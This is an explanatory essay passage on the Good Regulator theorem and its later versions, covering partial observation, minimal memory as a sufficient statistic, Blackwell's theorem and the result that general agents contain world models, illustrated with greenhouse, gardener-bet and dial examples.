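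Using the theorem in practice also requires a substitute for K, which no algorithm can compute in general. Ruffini suggests compressing both records with the same software and comparing the compressed lengths. These lengths are only upper limits on K, so their difference may be larger or smaller than the true difference in K. For example, ordinary compression software would find almost no pattern in the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them.

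In some worlds, simple outputs do require the regulator to share information with the world, and no prior is needed. Ruffini proves that if the world's program and the output are enough to reconstruct the regulator, then M(W:R) is at least K(R) − K(z_on), apart from a logarithmic term. Swapping the roles of world and regulator gives a bound in terms of the gap Δ. If the regulator and the output are enough to reconstruct the world, then describing the world given the regulator takes only about K(z_on) more bits. M(W:R) is therefore at least about K(W) − K(z_on), which is at least about Δ.

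A dial with two positions meets this condition. Suppose the world's program contains a patternless list of n starting positions, one for each day, and the regulator can't see them but has its own list of turns. Every starting position can be worked out from the final positions and the turns. To bring the pointer to 0 every day, the regulator's list has to match the world's, so the two programs share about n bits. The condition is the algorithmic counterpart of Ashby's rule that no outcome may appear twice in a column, because the same list of turns takes different lists of starts to different outputs. The machine with the button breaks the rule, since holding the button down replaces every hidden string with the same zeros.

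## Regulators that see only part of the system

Suppose the greenhouse controller has to commit to an action the evening before, when it can see only whether the sky is clear, hazy or overcast. Each condition gives some indication of the next day's weather.

| Evening sky | Share of evenings | Frosty next day | Mild | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hazy | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
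| Overcast | 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Half of all days are still frosty, a quarter mild and a quarter sunny, and the outcome map is the same as before. But the controller now responds to an observation, X, instead of the system state, S, so its rule is p(R|X). The last three columns give the posterior, p(S|X), the probability of each state given the observation. Clear and hazy skies have the same posterior, with frost following each of them four times in five.

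No rule can keep the air warm every day. The best one heats after a clear or hazy evening and vents after an overcast one, which makes the air warm on 80% of days, cool on 10% and hot on 10%. Its outcome entropy is 0.922 bits, the lowest of the 27 possible maps from skies to actions.

### The 1970 diagrams and the 1970 proof

Conant and Ashby draw two diagrams of regulation. In one, the disturbances act directly on both the system and the regulator. In the other, information about the disturbances reaches the regulator only through the system. They write that the theorem "applies equally well" to both, because the regulator's inputs do not appear in the proof. But the proof can omit them only because it assumes that the regulator has full information about the system's state.

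The first diagram does no harm if the regulator sees every disturbance, because in Conant and Ashby's set-up the disturbances determine the state. The trouble starts when the regulator sees only some of them, or only an unreliable sign of them such as the evening sky. One can still work out p(R|S) for such a regulator:

p(r|s) = Σ p(x|s) p(r|x), summed over observations x.

A regulator that sees only part of the system can't set the probabilities of its actions separately for each system state. The 1970 lemma relies on changing what the regulator does in one state while leaving its behaviour in the others alone. For example, a controller that heats less often after clear evenings will heat less often before frosty, mild and sunny days alike, since a clear evening can precede any of them.

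The lemma is false for this controller. The best rule makes the air warm on frosty days that follow a clear or hazy evening, but cool on the 20% of frosty days that follow an overcast evening. The same state therefore leads to two outcomes, and the action is not a function of the state.

A deterministic outcome map is easier to accept when the regulator can act without seeing the whole state, because any remaining randomness, such as the next hour's wind, can then count as part of the state.

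### Observations that pose the same problem

Wentworth handles partial knowledge by changing the objective. The regulator maximises the expected value of a utility u(Z), which is

E[u(Z)] = Σ p(x) Σ p(r|x) V(r, x), where V(r, x) = Σ p(s|x) u(ψ(r, s)).

Here V(r, x) is the expected utility of taking action r after observing x. Each term in the sum involves only one observation, so the regulator can pick the best action for each observation separately. V depends on x only through the posterior p(s|x), so two observations with the same posterior give every action the same expected utility and have the same best actions.

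Warm air has a utility of 1 and anything else has 0. After a clear evening, heating has an expected utility of 0.8, venting 0.2 and idling 0.1. The expected utilities are the same after a hazy evening, so heating is best in both cases. After an overcast evening, venting has an expected utility of 0.8, idling 0.4 and heating 0.2.

When two actions are equally good, an optimal regulator's choice between them can depend on more than the posterior. Suppose two radio stations take turns broadcasting a perfectly reliable forecast, and both sometimes announce a mild day. Idling and venting both keep the air warm on mild days, so a controller could idle when one station announces a mild day and vent when the other does. This controller never randomises, and it has no unnecessary complexity by Conant and Ashby's standard. Wentworth's stricter standard also rules out variation in the action that does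 not improve the result. Under this standard, the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the posterior. If the observation determines the state, the posterior is a function of the state, so the regulator's action is again a function of S, as in the 1970 theorem.

Both steps assume that the observation affects the outcome only through the state and the action. If cloud cover also kept the greenhouse warm overnight, a designer would have to include cloud cover in the state, and clear and hazy evenings would no longer have the same posterior.

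Control theory has a similar result for decisions made over time. According to *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), the optimal control law depends on past observations only through the conditional distribution of the state. This turns the problem into one with complete information, whose "states" are probability distributions over the original states. The achievable cost is at least the cost with full knowledge and at most the cost with no observations. In the greenhouse, the air is not warm on 0% of days when the regulator has full knowledge, 20% when it sees the evening sky, and 50% when it observes nothing.

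### Whether the result holds for entropy

Wentworth was unsure whether the result carried over to minimum entropy, because the choices for different observations then interact. This interaction occurs, for example, in a district where only 2% of evenings are overcast and each sky has the same posterior as before. A controller that always heats has an outcome entropy of 0.745 bits. Switching to venting after overcast evenings raises the entropy to 0.750 bits, because it brings in cool air, which never occurs when the controller always heats. A controller that always vents also has an entropy of 0.745 bits, and switching to heating after overcast evenings raises it to 0.835. The best action after an overcast evening therefore depends on what the controller does after other evenings, whereas by expected utility venting is best after an overcast evening whatever the controller does after the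 others.

Harwood nevertheless showed, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, that an entropy-minimising regulator without unnecessary complexity also chooses its actions as a function of the posterior. The proof first uses the concavity of entropy to rule out random choices that affect the outcome distribution. It then applies a similar argument to two observations that share a posterior.

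Suppose observations x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, and the regulator takes action r₁ after the first and r₂ after the second. Because the posteriors match, each action has the same outcome distribution after x₁ as after x₂. As far as outcomes go, the regulator might as well be facing a single observation and choosing randomly, taking r₁ with probability

λ = p(x₁) / (p(x₁) + p(x₂)).

Let P₁ be the outcome distribution if the regulator took r₁ after both observations, and P₂ the distribution if it took r₂ after both, with its other responses unchanged. The actual distribution is λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this mixture is at least the weighted average of H(P₁) and H(P₂), and it is strictly higher unless P₁ and P₂ are equal. If they differ, the regulator could lower the entropy by taking one of the two actions after both observations. If they are equal, taking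 the same action after both leaves the outcome distribution unchanged and makes the regulator simpler.

In the original district, suppose the controller heats after clear evenings but vents after hazy and overcast ones. The air is then warm on 68% of days, cool on 26% and hot on 6%, for an entropy of 1.127 bits. Clear evenings are 60% of the evenings that are clear or hazy, so this distribution is a 60–40 mixture of the distributions from heating after both kinds of evening (0.922 bits) and from venting after both (1 bit). Responding the same way to clear and hazy evenings therefore gives lower entropy than responding differently, whether the controller heats or vents.

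Wentworth's worry does not invalidate the proof, because the proof holds the rest of the policy fixed, whatever that policy is, and compares ways of responding to the pair. It never optimises one observation in isolation. Harwood's version also allows the outcome to be random even when the state and action are fixed, which the 1970 theorem does not.

### A model of the posterior

The object that the regulator is supposed to model has changed. In 1970 it was the state. In both of these versions it is the posterior under a given joint distribution of observations and states,

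p(s|x) = p(x, s) / p(x).

When a regulator sees only part of the system, frequencies matter even if the objective is a fixed utility. A controller that sees the weather itself can keep the greenhouse warm in any climate with the same map, but one that sees only the evening sky can't. Suppose someone moves it to a milder region where 10% of days are frosty, 45% mild and 45% sunny, and a clear evening still precedes 48% of frosty days and 12% of all others. The probability of frost after a clear evening is then only about 31%, so the controller should vent where it used to heat. Only p(S) has changed, while the utility, the outcome map and the probability of each sky given the weather are the same as before.

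When entropy is the objective, the frequencies determine each posterior and also which action the regulator should take given that posterior, as the district with few overcast evenings shows. By Harwood's theorem, the best action is some function of the posterior, but that function can change with how often the other posteriors occur.

If a green evening sky has probability zero, the posterior over the weather given a green sky is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so neither theorem specifies how the controller should respond to one. A designer may well have an opinion about what weather a green sky would bring, but can't derive it from the joint distribution.

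Being a function of the posterior is also a weak requirement, because the function can discard most of the posterior. If warm air has a utility of 1, the controller only needs to know whether frost is more likely than not. If it is, heating is best, and otherwise venting is at least as good as any other action. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes the general point that a model of the outcomes is sufficient for maximising expected utility, but that the least a regulator needs is a model of the utility. Wentworth replied that this was right about the original theorem and at least partly right about the newer version.

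Like the 1970 theorem, neither of these concerns the regulator's internal structure. Harwood calls the result "behavioural" and distinguishes it from the agent-like structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Harwood adds that one can read "posterior" as an ordinary conditional distribution, without supposing that the regulator has or updates beliefs.

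### Thermostats that sense the room

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) introduces the set-up with a thermostat that measures the outside temperature and acts on the room. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that an ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, not the state, and that the theorem therefore excludes every controller that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can draw a separate diagram for each moment and join them in a chain.

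The version with partial knowledge partly settles this. For a single step, the observation X can be the current room temperature, and the state S can include both that temperature and the heat about to leak through the walls. The posterior theorems then apply to that step. They don't apply unchanged over many steps, because they take the joint distribution of X and S as given, and here it depends on the regulator, since the thermostat's action affects what it will observe later. The control-theory result does cover such sequences, but for accumulated costs, not for the entropy of the outcome.

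Kennaway's practical complaint, which is harder to answer, is that precision temperature controllers work well while sensing only the temperature they control, with no apparent model of the room. Another commenter pointed out that the theorems concern only optimal regulators, and a controller can work well without being optimal.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

Harwood also repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem. A thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F (177°C) has a very low outcome entropy, even though that temperature would kill anyone living there. This is the same objection as the one about streets reliably full of garbage, and the same reply applies, because Conant and Ashby claimed only to make outcomes regular.

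The objection is more serious, though, when the regulator has only partial knowledge, because always producing a bad outcome gives lower entropy than producing a good one only some of the time. Suppose the greenhouse controller can also open the roof, which makes the air cool in any weather. If the controller sees the weather, it can get zero entropy by keeping the air always warm or always cool, so at least one optimal regulator is useful. If it sees only the sky, its best policy for keeping the air warm has an entropy of 0.922 bits, while leaving the roof open still has zero, so every optimal regulator leaves the plants in the cold.

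Harwood's explainer suggests treating low entropy as a necessary or desirable condition for good regulation, but not a sufficient one. Low entropy does seem desirable. As Harwood argues elsewhere, a thermostat that averages 25°C by ranging evenly from −25°C to 75°C is worse than one that stays close to 25°C. But calling low entropy necessary is too strong if that means entropy must be minimal. In the district with few overcast evenings and no opening roof, the controller that keeps the air warm most often, on 80% of days, has slightly higher entropy than the one that always heats, which succeeds on 78.8% of days.

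Conant and Ashby's criterion lacks the relative entropy term used in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. That term measures how far outcomes are from a fixed target, so it distinguishes a room at 350°F from a comfortable one. Ruffini's comparison with an unregulated run solves part of the problem, because a regulator gets no credit for doing nothing while a city fills with garbage by itself. But a regulator that dumped garbage in a city with a mix of clean and dirty streets would still pass.

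### Recoding utility as entropy

In Wentworth's coin-flip defence of the entropy criterion, a result with utility U comes with a string of flips, Z, whose entropy is −U bits. The average entropy of Z once U is known is therefore exactly −E[U]. But the regulator minimises the entropy of Z without conditioning on U, and the two differ by the information that Z carries about U:

H(Z) = H(Z|U) + I(Z; U) = −E[U] + I(Z; U).

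The last term can change which action is selected. Suppose one action always gives a utility of −2, and another gives 0 or −3 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected utility, −1.5 against −2, but minimising entropy selects the first. Under the coin-flip code, the first action always produces two flips, so H(Z) is 2 bits. The second produces either no flips or three, which averages 1.5 bits. The length of the string also reveals the utility, which adds one bit, so H(Z) is 2.5 bits.

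No choice of strings makes I(Z; U) zero when the utility varies. Different utilities require strings with different entropies, so the string's distribution has to depend on the utility.

However, the designer can make I(Z; U) unimportant by multiplying every utility by a large enough positive number m. This doesn't change which action is best, but it multiplies the first term by m, while I(Z; U) can never exceed the logarithm of the number of different utility values. In the example, the entropies become 2m and 1.5m + 1, so the action with the higher expected utility also has the lower entropy once m is above 2. With finitely many observations, actions and utility values, a large enough m always ensures that every entropy-minimising regulator maximises expected utility. Harwood's proof covers this construction, but the 1970 proof does not.

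## Regulators that must store information for a task not yet known

The greenhouse controller that sees only the evening sky can discard most of its posterior because its task is fixed in advance. In the last theorem of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, often called the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, the regulator makes an observation and stores a summary of it before receiving its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough and the summary must be as small as possible, it must keep every difference between posteriors and nothing else. Unlike the theorems about p(R|S) and p(R|X), which concern only behaviour, this one concerns what the regulator stores internally.

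### Two bets after dark

A gardener looks at the sky at sunset, which is grey or red equally often. The next day is dry with probability 0.6 after a grey sky and 0.9 after a red one. Once it is too dark to see the sky, a neighbour offers the gardener one of two bets that tomorrow will be dry. Both bets win 1 if the day is dry. If it is wet, the even bet loses 1 and the risky bet loses 3.

If a dry day has probability p, the even bet gains 2p − 1 on average, and the risky bet gains p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. The even bet breaks even at p = 0.5 and the risky bet at p = 0.75.

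| Bet | Average gain from taking it after a grey sky | After a red sky | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.2 | 0.8 | always take it |
| Risky | −0.6 | 0.6 | take it only after a red sky |

The gardener can forget the sky without loss when the bet is even, but not when it is risky. Without memory of the sky, the probability of a dry day is 0.75, the average of 0.6 and 0.9, so taking the risky bet gains nothing on average, the same as declining it. A gardener who remembers the colour gains 0.6 on half of all evenings, or 0.3 on average. If the risky bet comes up with probability η, forgetting the sky therefore loses an average of 0.3η per evening and saves one bit of memory.

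### The theorem and its proof

In general, the regulator sees X and stores a summary M of it. It then receives Y, which selects the task, and chooses an action R using only M and Y. The outcome depends on the action, the system state S and the task. For the gardener, X is the sky, M is what the gardener remembers of it, Y is the bet on offer, and S is tomorrow's weather. Wentworth gives four conditions.

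- The regulator achieves the highest possible expected utility.
- X arrives before Y, and the regulator has to keep whatever it will need from X until it acts.
- M contains as little information as possible, given that the regulator performs optimally.
- The tasks are rich enough. Whenever two observations have different posteriors, there is at least one task in which the best action differs between them.

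The conclusion is that, for any two observations x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if p(S|x) = p(S|x′).

The proof is easiest when each observation and task have a single best action, and all observations and tasks considered have positive probability.

Suppose x and x′ have different posteriors but the same summary. By the richness condition, some task has one best action after x and another after x′. In that task, the regulator has the same information after both observations, so it must behave the same way and will do worse than the best action after at least one of them. This lowers its expected utility, so an optimal regulator must have different summaries for different posteriors.

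Now suppose x and x′ have the same posterior but different summaries. As with a single known task, the expected utility of an action depends on the observation only through the posterior, so in every task the same action is best after either observation. The regulator could therefore merge the two summaries and perform just as well. If the summaries have probabilities a and b, merging them reduces the entropy of M by (a + b) h₂(a/(a + b)) bits, which is positive. M therefore contained more information than necessary, which contradicts the third condition.

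M is thus a relabelling of the posterior, or "isomorphic" to it in Wentworth's terms. The gardener has two possible posteriors, so M has two values and holds one bit.

Wentworth assumes that the optimal regulator is unique, but says the conclusion holds without this assumption. That is true if the richness condition is strict enough. Suppose the sky is sometimes pink, with a posterior of exactly 0.75. Taking and declining the risky bet are equally good after a pink sky, but only taking it is best after a red one. The sets of best actions differ, yet a gardener who remembers pink skies as red does just as well. When there are ties, the richness condition must therefore require, for each pair of posteriors, a task in which no action is best under both.

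The theorem also needs Y to be independent of X and S taken together, as it is in Wentworth's formulas. If Y can add information about the state, storing the posterior on S may not be enough. Suppose that at sunset the gardener hears a 0 or a 1 chosen by a coin toss. After dark, a note arrives with the same digit if tomorrow will be dry and the other digit if it will be wet. The digit heard at sunset gives no information about the weather by itself, so both digits give the same posterior, and a gardener who stored only the posterior would forget the digit. But the digit and the note together reveal tomorrow's weather exactly.

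### How varied the tasks have to be

A short list of bets can meet the richness condition. Two different posteriors assign different probabilities to at least one state. A bet on that state that wins 1 or loses c breaks even at a probability of c/(1 + c), so one can choose c to put the break-even point between those two probabilities. With finitely many observations, one such bet for each pair of posteriors is enough. When the state has only two values, the posteriors can be ordered by the probability they assign to one of those values, and k different posteriors need only k − 1 bets, one for each neighboring pair.

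A single task can also be enough. The risky bet alone separates the gardener's two posteriors. More generally, the gardener could be asked for a number q and given a penalty of (q − S)², where S is 1 for a dry day and 0 for a wet one. The average penalty is smallest when q equals the posterior probability of a dry day, so different posteriors have different best answers. The theorem requires the best actions to differ whenever the posteriors do, and having many tasks is one way to meet that requirement.

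A later input is probably still the most natural way to ensure that every change in the posterior changes the best strategy. In the comments under the post, Wentworth argues that this would be much less plausible without one. With a later input, a strategy contains a plan for each task that might come up, so changing any of these plans changes the strategy.

### Tasks that are rare or never come up

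If η is zero, the gardener never faces the risky bet, and the smallest optimal memory stores nothing. This is true even if the gardener knows how the bet works and has a good idea of when to take it, because a task with probability zero contributes nothing to expected utility.

For any η above zero, exact optimality requires storing the full bit, even if the neighbour offers the risky bet only once in a million evenings. But if the bet comes up once in a thousand evenings, a gardener who always forgets the sky loses an average of only 0.0003 per evening, out of an achievable average of about 0.4998. If maintaining the bit reduces the payoff by more than that, the gardener does better to forget. Rare tasks therefore constrain a nearly optimal regulator only weakly, as rare states do under the entropy criterion. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) examines quantitatively what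 low average regret requires.

A regulator can perform nearly optimally with a memory that only partly distinguishes the two posteriors. A gardener who misremembers the colour on one evening in twenty gains 0.27 on average from the risky bet, instead of 0.3, although the memory carries only 0.71 bits about the sky.

The average memory needed, H(M), depends on how often each observation occurs. Suppose red skies appear on only one evening in a hundred, with the same two posteriors. Remembering the colour then takes an average of 0.081 bits per evening, about a twelfth of the earlier amount, but its value when the risky bet comes up falls to a fiftieth, from 0.3 to 0.006. Recording a rare observation can therefore gain less per bit, even though it takes less memory on average.

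The figure of 0.081 bits also assumes that the gardener can encode many evenings together. A memory for a single evening still needs two possible values. The theorem would still hold if memory were measured by the number of values, as in Ashby's variety, because M needs at least one value for each posterior. Storing the colour would then require a full bit, however rare red skies were.

### A memory too small for the posterior

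The probabilities of the tasks matter even more when the regulator can't store the whole posterior. Suppose there is also a stormy sky, after which the next day is dry with probability 0.2, and the three skies are equally common. The gardener's memory has only two values, so two of the skies have to share a value.

| What the gardener remembers | Average gain from the even bet | Average gain from the risky bet |
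|---|---|---|
| All three skies | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Whether the sky was stormy | 0.333 | 0 |
| Whether the sky was red | 0.267 | 0.200 |

Each two-valued memory in the table is perfect for one bet and worse for the other. Remembering whether the sky was red is better when the risky bet comes up more than a quarter of the time, and remembering whether the sky was stormy is better when that bet comes up less often. The posteriors are the same in both cases, so the frequency of the bets alone determines what the gardener should store.

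*Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 post that asks when agents with different goals would keep the same information, shows that this difficulty is general. At any size too small to hold full information about the system, no one summary is best for every utility function. Even for a single utility function, the best larger summary does not always keep the information in the best smaller one. The post gives an example in which the best three-valued summary and the best four-valued summary have no information in common.

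### Sufficient statistics and Blackwell's theorem

In statistics, a summary of X is a sufficient statistic for S if, given the summary, the rest of X provides no further information about S. For ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient because, given that number, the order of the tosses provides no further information about the bias. The count reduces 1,024 possible sequences to eleven values. A sufficient statistic is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it.

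The posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic when every state has positive probability. It contains everything that X reveals about S, and it can be computed from any other summary that does. Wentworth's M is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic held in a regulator's memory. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, had already used this idea to put experiments into a standard form, replacing each observation with what is in effect the posterior under equal prior probabilities.

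The regulator theorem leaves open whether changing the frequencies of the states changes which observations M must separate. It doesn't, as long as the same states can occur, because two observations x and x′ have the same posterior exactly when the ratio p(x|s)/p(x′|s) is the same for every state s that can occur, and this ratio doesn't depend on p(S). If a state's probability falls to zero, M no longer has to separate observations that differ only in how strongly they point to that state.

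The frequencies do affect which task requires the distinction. A red sky precedes 60% of the gardener's dry days and 20% of the wet ones. Suppose these figures also hold in a wetter region, where only 30% of days are dry. The probability of a dry day is then about 0.18 after a grey sky and 0.56 after a red one. The gardener should decline the risky bet after either sky but take the even bet only after a red one, so only the even bet now requires remembering the sky.

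David Blackwell's theorem on comparing experiments explains why a variety of tasks leads to sufficient statistics. An experiment here is anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the state, such as looking at the sky. Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone who sees only A's result could reproduce B's by adding random noise. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that B is a garbling of A if and only if every decision-maker, with any prior and any loss function, does at least as well with A as with B.

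One direction is simple, because a person with the better experiment can add the noise and then do whatever the other person would have done. The converse takes more work. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it for finite sets, and *Natural Abstraction* gives a geometric version. Each experiment defines a convex set containing every way action probabilities could depend on the state if someone acted on the experiment's result. If experiment A cannot reproduce experiment B, the policy of announcing B's result lies outside A's set, so a flat surface separates the policy from the set. The coefficients of that surface define the payoffs of a task in which a person with B does strictly better than a person with A.

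The gardener's memory is always a garbling of the sky because it is made from the sky alone. It serves every possible task as well as the sky does only if the reverse also holds, meaning that someone with only the memory could generate an imitation sky with the same statistical relation to the weather. This is possible exactly when the memory is sufficient. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the same ordering in terms of posteriors, which are more spread out for a more informative experiment. Seeing the sky gives a posterior of 0.6 or 0.9, while forgetting it always gives their average, 0.75.

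Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) also introduced weaker comparisons that consider only decision problems of a limited size. With two states, all of these are equivalent to the full comparison, so bets that one can only take or decline are enough. With more states, such bets may not be enough to rank every pair of experiments. Wentworth's theorem requires only separating different posteriors, which is less than a full ranking, and these bets do that for any number of states.

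The mathematical core of the Gooder Regulator theorem is thus much older than the post. *Natural Abstraction* derives the theorem from a version of Blackwell's ordering in which utility depends on the observation only through the system state. Two parts of Wentworth's version do seem new, at least in a theorem about regulators. The richness condition replaces "every decision problem" with a particular set of tasks, which may be small. The summary is also part of the regulator, so a penalty on memory turns a statement about useful information into one about what the regulator stores.

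### Whether the memory contains the posterior

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* disputes this, because quite different systems can lead to the same M. In a town where the probabilities of a dry day were 0.55 and 0.95 instead of 0.6 and 0.9, the gardener would still remember only "grey" or "red". This summary distinguishes the posteriors but does not contain the probabilities.

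The objection seems right, but *Natural Abstraction* accepts that a regulator able to perform optimally in any task must model the whole posterior, because its policy has to fit the probabilities that each summary represents. One could recover those probabilities by offering the regulator bets with many different break-even points and noting where it stops accepting. The two bets in the example show only that the probability of a dry day is between 0.5 and 0.75 after a grey sky and above 0.75 after a red one.

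A switch with positions for grey and red, together with a list of which bets to take in each position, would meet the theorem's conditions. The switch is an internal part that carries the right information, but nothing in the device has to represent a probability or calculate with one. *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, in which Wentworth restates the theorem as a result about what kinds of agents a selection process favours, nevertheless concludes that the system's internal structure "includes an explicit Bayesian world model".

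### Neural networks

Several commenters under the post saw an application to artificial neural networks. One treated the training data as X and the network's weights as M. Training extracts information from the data and stores it in the weights, and the network later has to classify new images without access to the data. Wentworth suggested treating whatever the network should predict as S and stressed that the weights would contain only the information about S available in the training data.

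Another commenter concluded more boldly that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The commenter argued that training gives increasing weight to the parts of a network that make nearly optimal decisions, and that those parts have to compress and store what they learn. The commenter had reservations about the richness condition, because real training data may not be varied enough for every difference in the posterior to matter. In that case, the weights would store the information that had affected performance so far in training. The commenter also admitted to lacking the mathematical background to assess the post, and to possibly "making mountains out of molehills".

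Wentworth called this account basically correct but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully deciding which parts of the network and its training correspond to X, Y, M and the other variables. The answer would vary with the network's design, though Wentworth expected this to be possible for most designs in use. Wentworth regarded the theorem as a side project and thought it more promising to ask when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure and not just its input–output behaviour.

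A further comment was that if the regulator's designer can only estimate how often each X and Y occurs, a summary fitted exactly to those estimates may be too narrow, and it could be better to leave some room for other cases. For example, a designer who has never seen the risky bet would estimate η as zero and give the gardener no memory of the sky.

The condition that M be as small as possible is also doubtful for neural networks, because ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and need not remove every unnecessary detail from the weights. Without that condition, the theorem still implies that an optimal regulator with rich enough tasks must store enough information to determine the posterior. But a complete copy of the training data would also contain enough information, so this result alone doesn't show that a network has extracted a model from its data.

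## Agents that must do well on every goal

When the risky bet was rare, the gardener could forget the sky with little effect on its average performance. A stricter requirement is that an agent do well on every goal in some class, however rarely anyone sets that goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent meets such a requirement for long enough goals, an observer can work out the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices alone.

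### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent always sees the current state. Every state must be reachable from every other. The distribution p(S) is not fixed, because how often each state occurs depends partly on the agent's actions.

A worn dial with positions 0 to 3 is a small example. The agent can turn the pointer one step forward, with 3 wrapping around to 0, or press a button. The button works only at position 3, where it sends the pointer to 1 with probability P and otherwise leaves it at 3.

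In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a given set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. For example, "eventually press at 3, land on 1 at the next step, and eventually return to 3" has a depth of three. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them.

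The agent chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The criterion is worst-case over goals, but the probability of success on each goal is an average over chance events in the environment.

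### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Suppose the pointer starts at 0 and the agent receives a goal with two alternatives:

- press the button first, and later press it ten times at position 3, with at most k of those ten presses succeeding;
- turn the pointer first, and later press the button ten times at position 3, with more than k of them succeeding.

The first action commits the agent to one alternative. After that, the agent can only keep returning to state 3 and pressing, which it can always do because every state is reachable and the goal has no deadline. It can't influence how many presses succeed, so the best possible chance of completing each alternative is a binomial probability, the same as for counting heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. The next table gives these chances for P = 0.3.

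| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | turn |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | turn |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | turn |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | press |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | press |

A perfect agent switches from turning to pressing at k = 3, the median number of successes. An observer can use this switch to estimate P without watching the button work or fail. The observer asks for the agent's first action at each k, then divides the switching point by the number of attempts to get an estimate of 0.3.

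An imperfect agent may pick the worse alternative, but only if that alternative's chance is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. With δ = 0.1, the agent still has to switch at 3. With δ = 0.4, it could switch at 2, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617. The observer would then estimate P as 0.2.

To get a general bound, let X be the number of successes in N attempts and let k* be the smallest k at which the agent chooses "at most k". This choice implies that Pr(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ) Pr(X > k*). The two probabilities add up to 1, so

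Pr(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

The agent's opposite choice at k* − 1 gives the same lower limit for Pr(X ≥ k*). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that X lies at least t standard deviations from its mean on a given side is at most 1/(1 + t²). Combined with the two lower limits, this bound implies that k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. The mean is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N gives an error of at most √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))).

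Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for acting in the right state and one for the result, and the choice of first action adds one more. N attempts therefore need a depth of n = 2N + 1, and the bound on the estimate P̂ becomes

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole transition function. Richens and colleagues do not count the deterministic policy of the 1970 theorem as meaningful evidence of a model. An agent that does well on every goal, by contrast, could not confuse the original turning dial with the rewired one, because some goals need different turns on the two. But their theorem is about information in the agent's policy, and they say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

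### Rare states and rare transitions

The next table gives the error bound for goals of depth 201, which allow 100 attempts, when δ is 0.1.

| P | Error bound | Bound as a share of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.0105 | 105% |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 333% |

As P falls, the absolute error shrinks but the relative error grows. When P is 0.001, all 100 presses fail about 90% of the time, so "at most k successes" is the better alternative for every k. An agent that believed the button never worked would make the same choices. Richens and colleagues accept that there can be "low probability transitions that the agent is not required to learn". For P = 0.001, the bound is smaller than P only at depths above about 2,200.

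Suppose gales are rare, hitting the greenhouse on one day in a million, and venting in a gale wrecks it half the time. Mishandling these gales barely affects the controller's score under the entropy criterion. But a goal can require the controller to vent in a hundred gales and suffer at most k wrecks. With no deadline, the controller can wait the hundred million days that this takes on average. The error bound for the chance of a wreck is 0.053, the same as for weekly gales, because the formula doesn't include how often gales occur.

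The change from calm weather to a gale has a probability of one in a million, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about transitions that rare. A controller might therefore have to know fairly precisely what venting does in a gale while having little idea how often gales come. This is still an improvement on a criterion with a fixed p(S).

The gain depends on the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. If gales never occur, no goal can test the controller in one, so the theorem still doesn't cover states of probability zero. A wrecked greenhouse must also be repairable, since otherwise the controller could never return it to the other states. The theorem therefore excludes irreversible disasters, for which a designer might most want a guarantee.

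The remark about unlearned transitions is right about the goals in the proof, but those are only a small part of the class. An agent that met the requirement on every goal would have to know more about rare transitions, because δ limits its failures relative to the best possible agent, even on goals that the best agent seldom achieves.

Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin, and a goal lets it choose between one successful press (P = 0.001) and nine heads in a row (probability about 0.002). Choosing the press would roughly halve its chance of success, so an agent with δ = 0.1 has to choose the coin. If the goal asks for eleven heads instead (probability about 0.0005), the agent has to choose the press. These two choices show that P is between about 0.0004 and 0.0022, using goals with a depth of no more than 23. An agent this competent would miss only much rarer transitions. But choosing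 wrongly between nine heads and the press loses only about one success in a thousand tries, so finding out whether a real agent was that good would take a very long test.

### Agents with only immediate goals

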